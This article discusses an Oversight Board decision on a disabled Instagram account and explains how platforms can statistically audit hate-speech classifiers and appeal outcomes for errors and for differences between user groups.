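On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanently disabled account, whose holder had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but said its decision was not a blanket endorsement of how Meta bans and restricts accounts. It also found that Meta had failed both the journalist and the man who threatened her.

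Someone without the journalist's contacts inside Meta would have had no recourse against the threats. SMEX, an organisation that works on digital rights in West Asia and North Africa, considers this a form of discrimination between users. The Board thought Meta's delay was also unfair to the account holder, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

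The Board doubted that Instagram's main intermediate penalty, a ban on live broadcasts, does much good. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, many of them never do, and this man's violations were in ordinary posts. The Board suggested making such accounts temporarily read-only. For serious threats with mitigating circumstances, it also wanted an option between the normal strike system and permanent removal.

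Many commenters on the case had lost accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation and said they had never posted anything of the kind. Others reported that they couldn't appeal, or that software seemed to have decided the appeal as well. The Board responded that platforms across the industry should publish the thresholds for each penalty, tell users what part automation played, let them give written reasons when they appeal, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. SMEX would also bar anyone from hearing an appeal against their own decision.

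The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It asked for detailed public figures on disabled accounts but did not ask Meta to compare error rates between groups.

### Auditing the accounts that were flagged

To measure precision, a platform can draw a random sample of flagged accounts and have careful reviewers judge each one. If 900 of 1,000 are hateful, precision is 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. A sample of this size from each group would easily distinguish a precision of 90% from one of 95%.

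The platform can use the same sample to calculate the false positive rate, without searching through innocent accounts. In the group with a base rate of 1%, the classifier flags 6,667 of a million accounts. If a tenth of these are innocent, there are about 667 false positives. Dividing by the number of innocent accounts gives a rate of 0.067%. Because hate is so rare, the rate barely changes whether there are 990,000 innocent accounts or 980,000.

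If innocent accounts in one group were twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other, reviewing 1,000 flagged accounts from each group would narrow the ratio to between about 1.6 and 2.6. Sampling innocent accounts directly is far less efficient, since even 10,000 from each group would be too few to detect a doubled risk reliably.

The calculation depends on knowing how large each group is. If the platform overestimates a group's size by a fifth, it will underestimate the group's false positive rate by about a sixth. For the reasons given earlier, the platform should also count only active accounts.

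### Auditing the accounts that were missed

Measuring the false negative rate takes much more work, because the platform has to look for hateful accounts among those its software did not flag. In the 1% group, 4,000 of the 993,333 unflagged accounts are hateful, or 0.4%, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts will contain about 40 hateful ones. The table shows what an audit of both groups would probably find, with ranges that should include the true figure in about 19 audits out of 20.

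| | 1% group | 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts among 1,000 flagged | about 100 | about 100 |
| Estimated false positive rate | 0.067% (0.055% to 0.080%) | 0.136% (0.111% to 0.161%) |
| Hateful accounts among 10,000 unflagged | about 40 | about 81 |
| Estimated false negative rate | 40% (31% to 46%) | 40% (34% to 45%) |

Even 10,000 reviews leave a lot of uncertainty. If the platform missed half of the hateful accounts in the 1% group instead of 40%, the sample would contain about 50 missed accounts instead of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing target groups is even harder, because 40 missed accounts spread across seven targets average fewer than six each, unless many of them attack several groups.

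Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which means reviewing a larger share of the accounts that are more likely to be hateful and then weighting the results to correct for this. The number of reviews this saves depends on how well the classifier's scores pick out the hateful accounts it missed. If the 3% of unflagged accounts with the highest scores contain half of the missed ones, the platform can get an equally precise estimate with about a third fewer reviews than simple random sampling requires. If they contain nine-tenths, it needs less than a quarter of the reviews. The platform still has to sample low-scoring accounts, because they will include hate that the classifier fails to recognise.

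Reviewers' mistakes matter more among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. If reviewers wrongly judge 0.4% of innocent accounts to be hateful, they will report about 80 missed accounts instead of 40. It is therefore worth having a second and third person, including someone who knows the dialect, check every account the first reviewer calls hateful and some of those the first reviewer cleared.

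One audit is not enough, since retraining a model or attracting different users can change its error rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* recommends keeping a running total of how far each new measurement exceeds an agreed limit, and raising an alarm when the total gets too large. This can detect a small but persistent gap that would pass each separate check. In the study's simulations, it also exposed nine of 21 corrected models that had never met the limit.

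### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Platforms already have records of appeals, but the share of appeals that succeed is not the share of all decisions that were wrong. According to the European Commission, users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act came into force, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, but many wrongly penalised users never appeal.

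Agarwal and colleagues propose using successful appeals only as a minimum estimate of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standards. A platform that had promised an error rate of 3% would have broken its promise, unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes or goodwill gestures. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the error rate is low, because few people may have appealed or the platform may have rejected good appeals.

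Outside bodies see an even more selective sample. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the Act, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that users had sent it more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions by March 2026. More than 5,000 were within its remit, but platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that the Centre could judge fewer than 150 on their merits. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. In one of them, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its decision. In most of the other suspension disputes, the Centre could only find for the user by default, and its decisions don't bind platforms.

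Appeals can mislead a platform that uses them to compare groups. Suppose it wrongly suspends 100 people in each of two equally large groups. In the first group 60 appeal, but in the second only 20 do, perhaps because fewer of them read the language of the form or expect a fair hearing. If half of the appeals in each group succeed, the records will show 30 mistakes in the first group and ten in the second. If reviewers also misread the second group's dialect and reject most of its appeals, the group that the platform treats worse will appear to have even fewer wrongful suspensions. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly warn against presenting their method as evidence of fairness. To find these mistakes, a platform has to randomly sample from all suspended users, including those who never appealed and those whose appeals it rejected.
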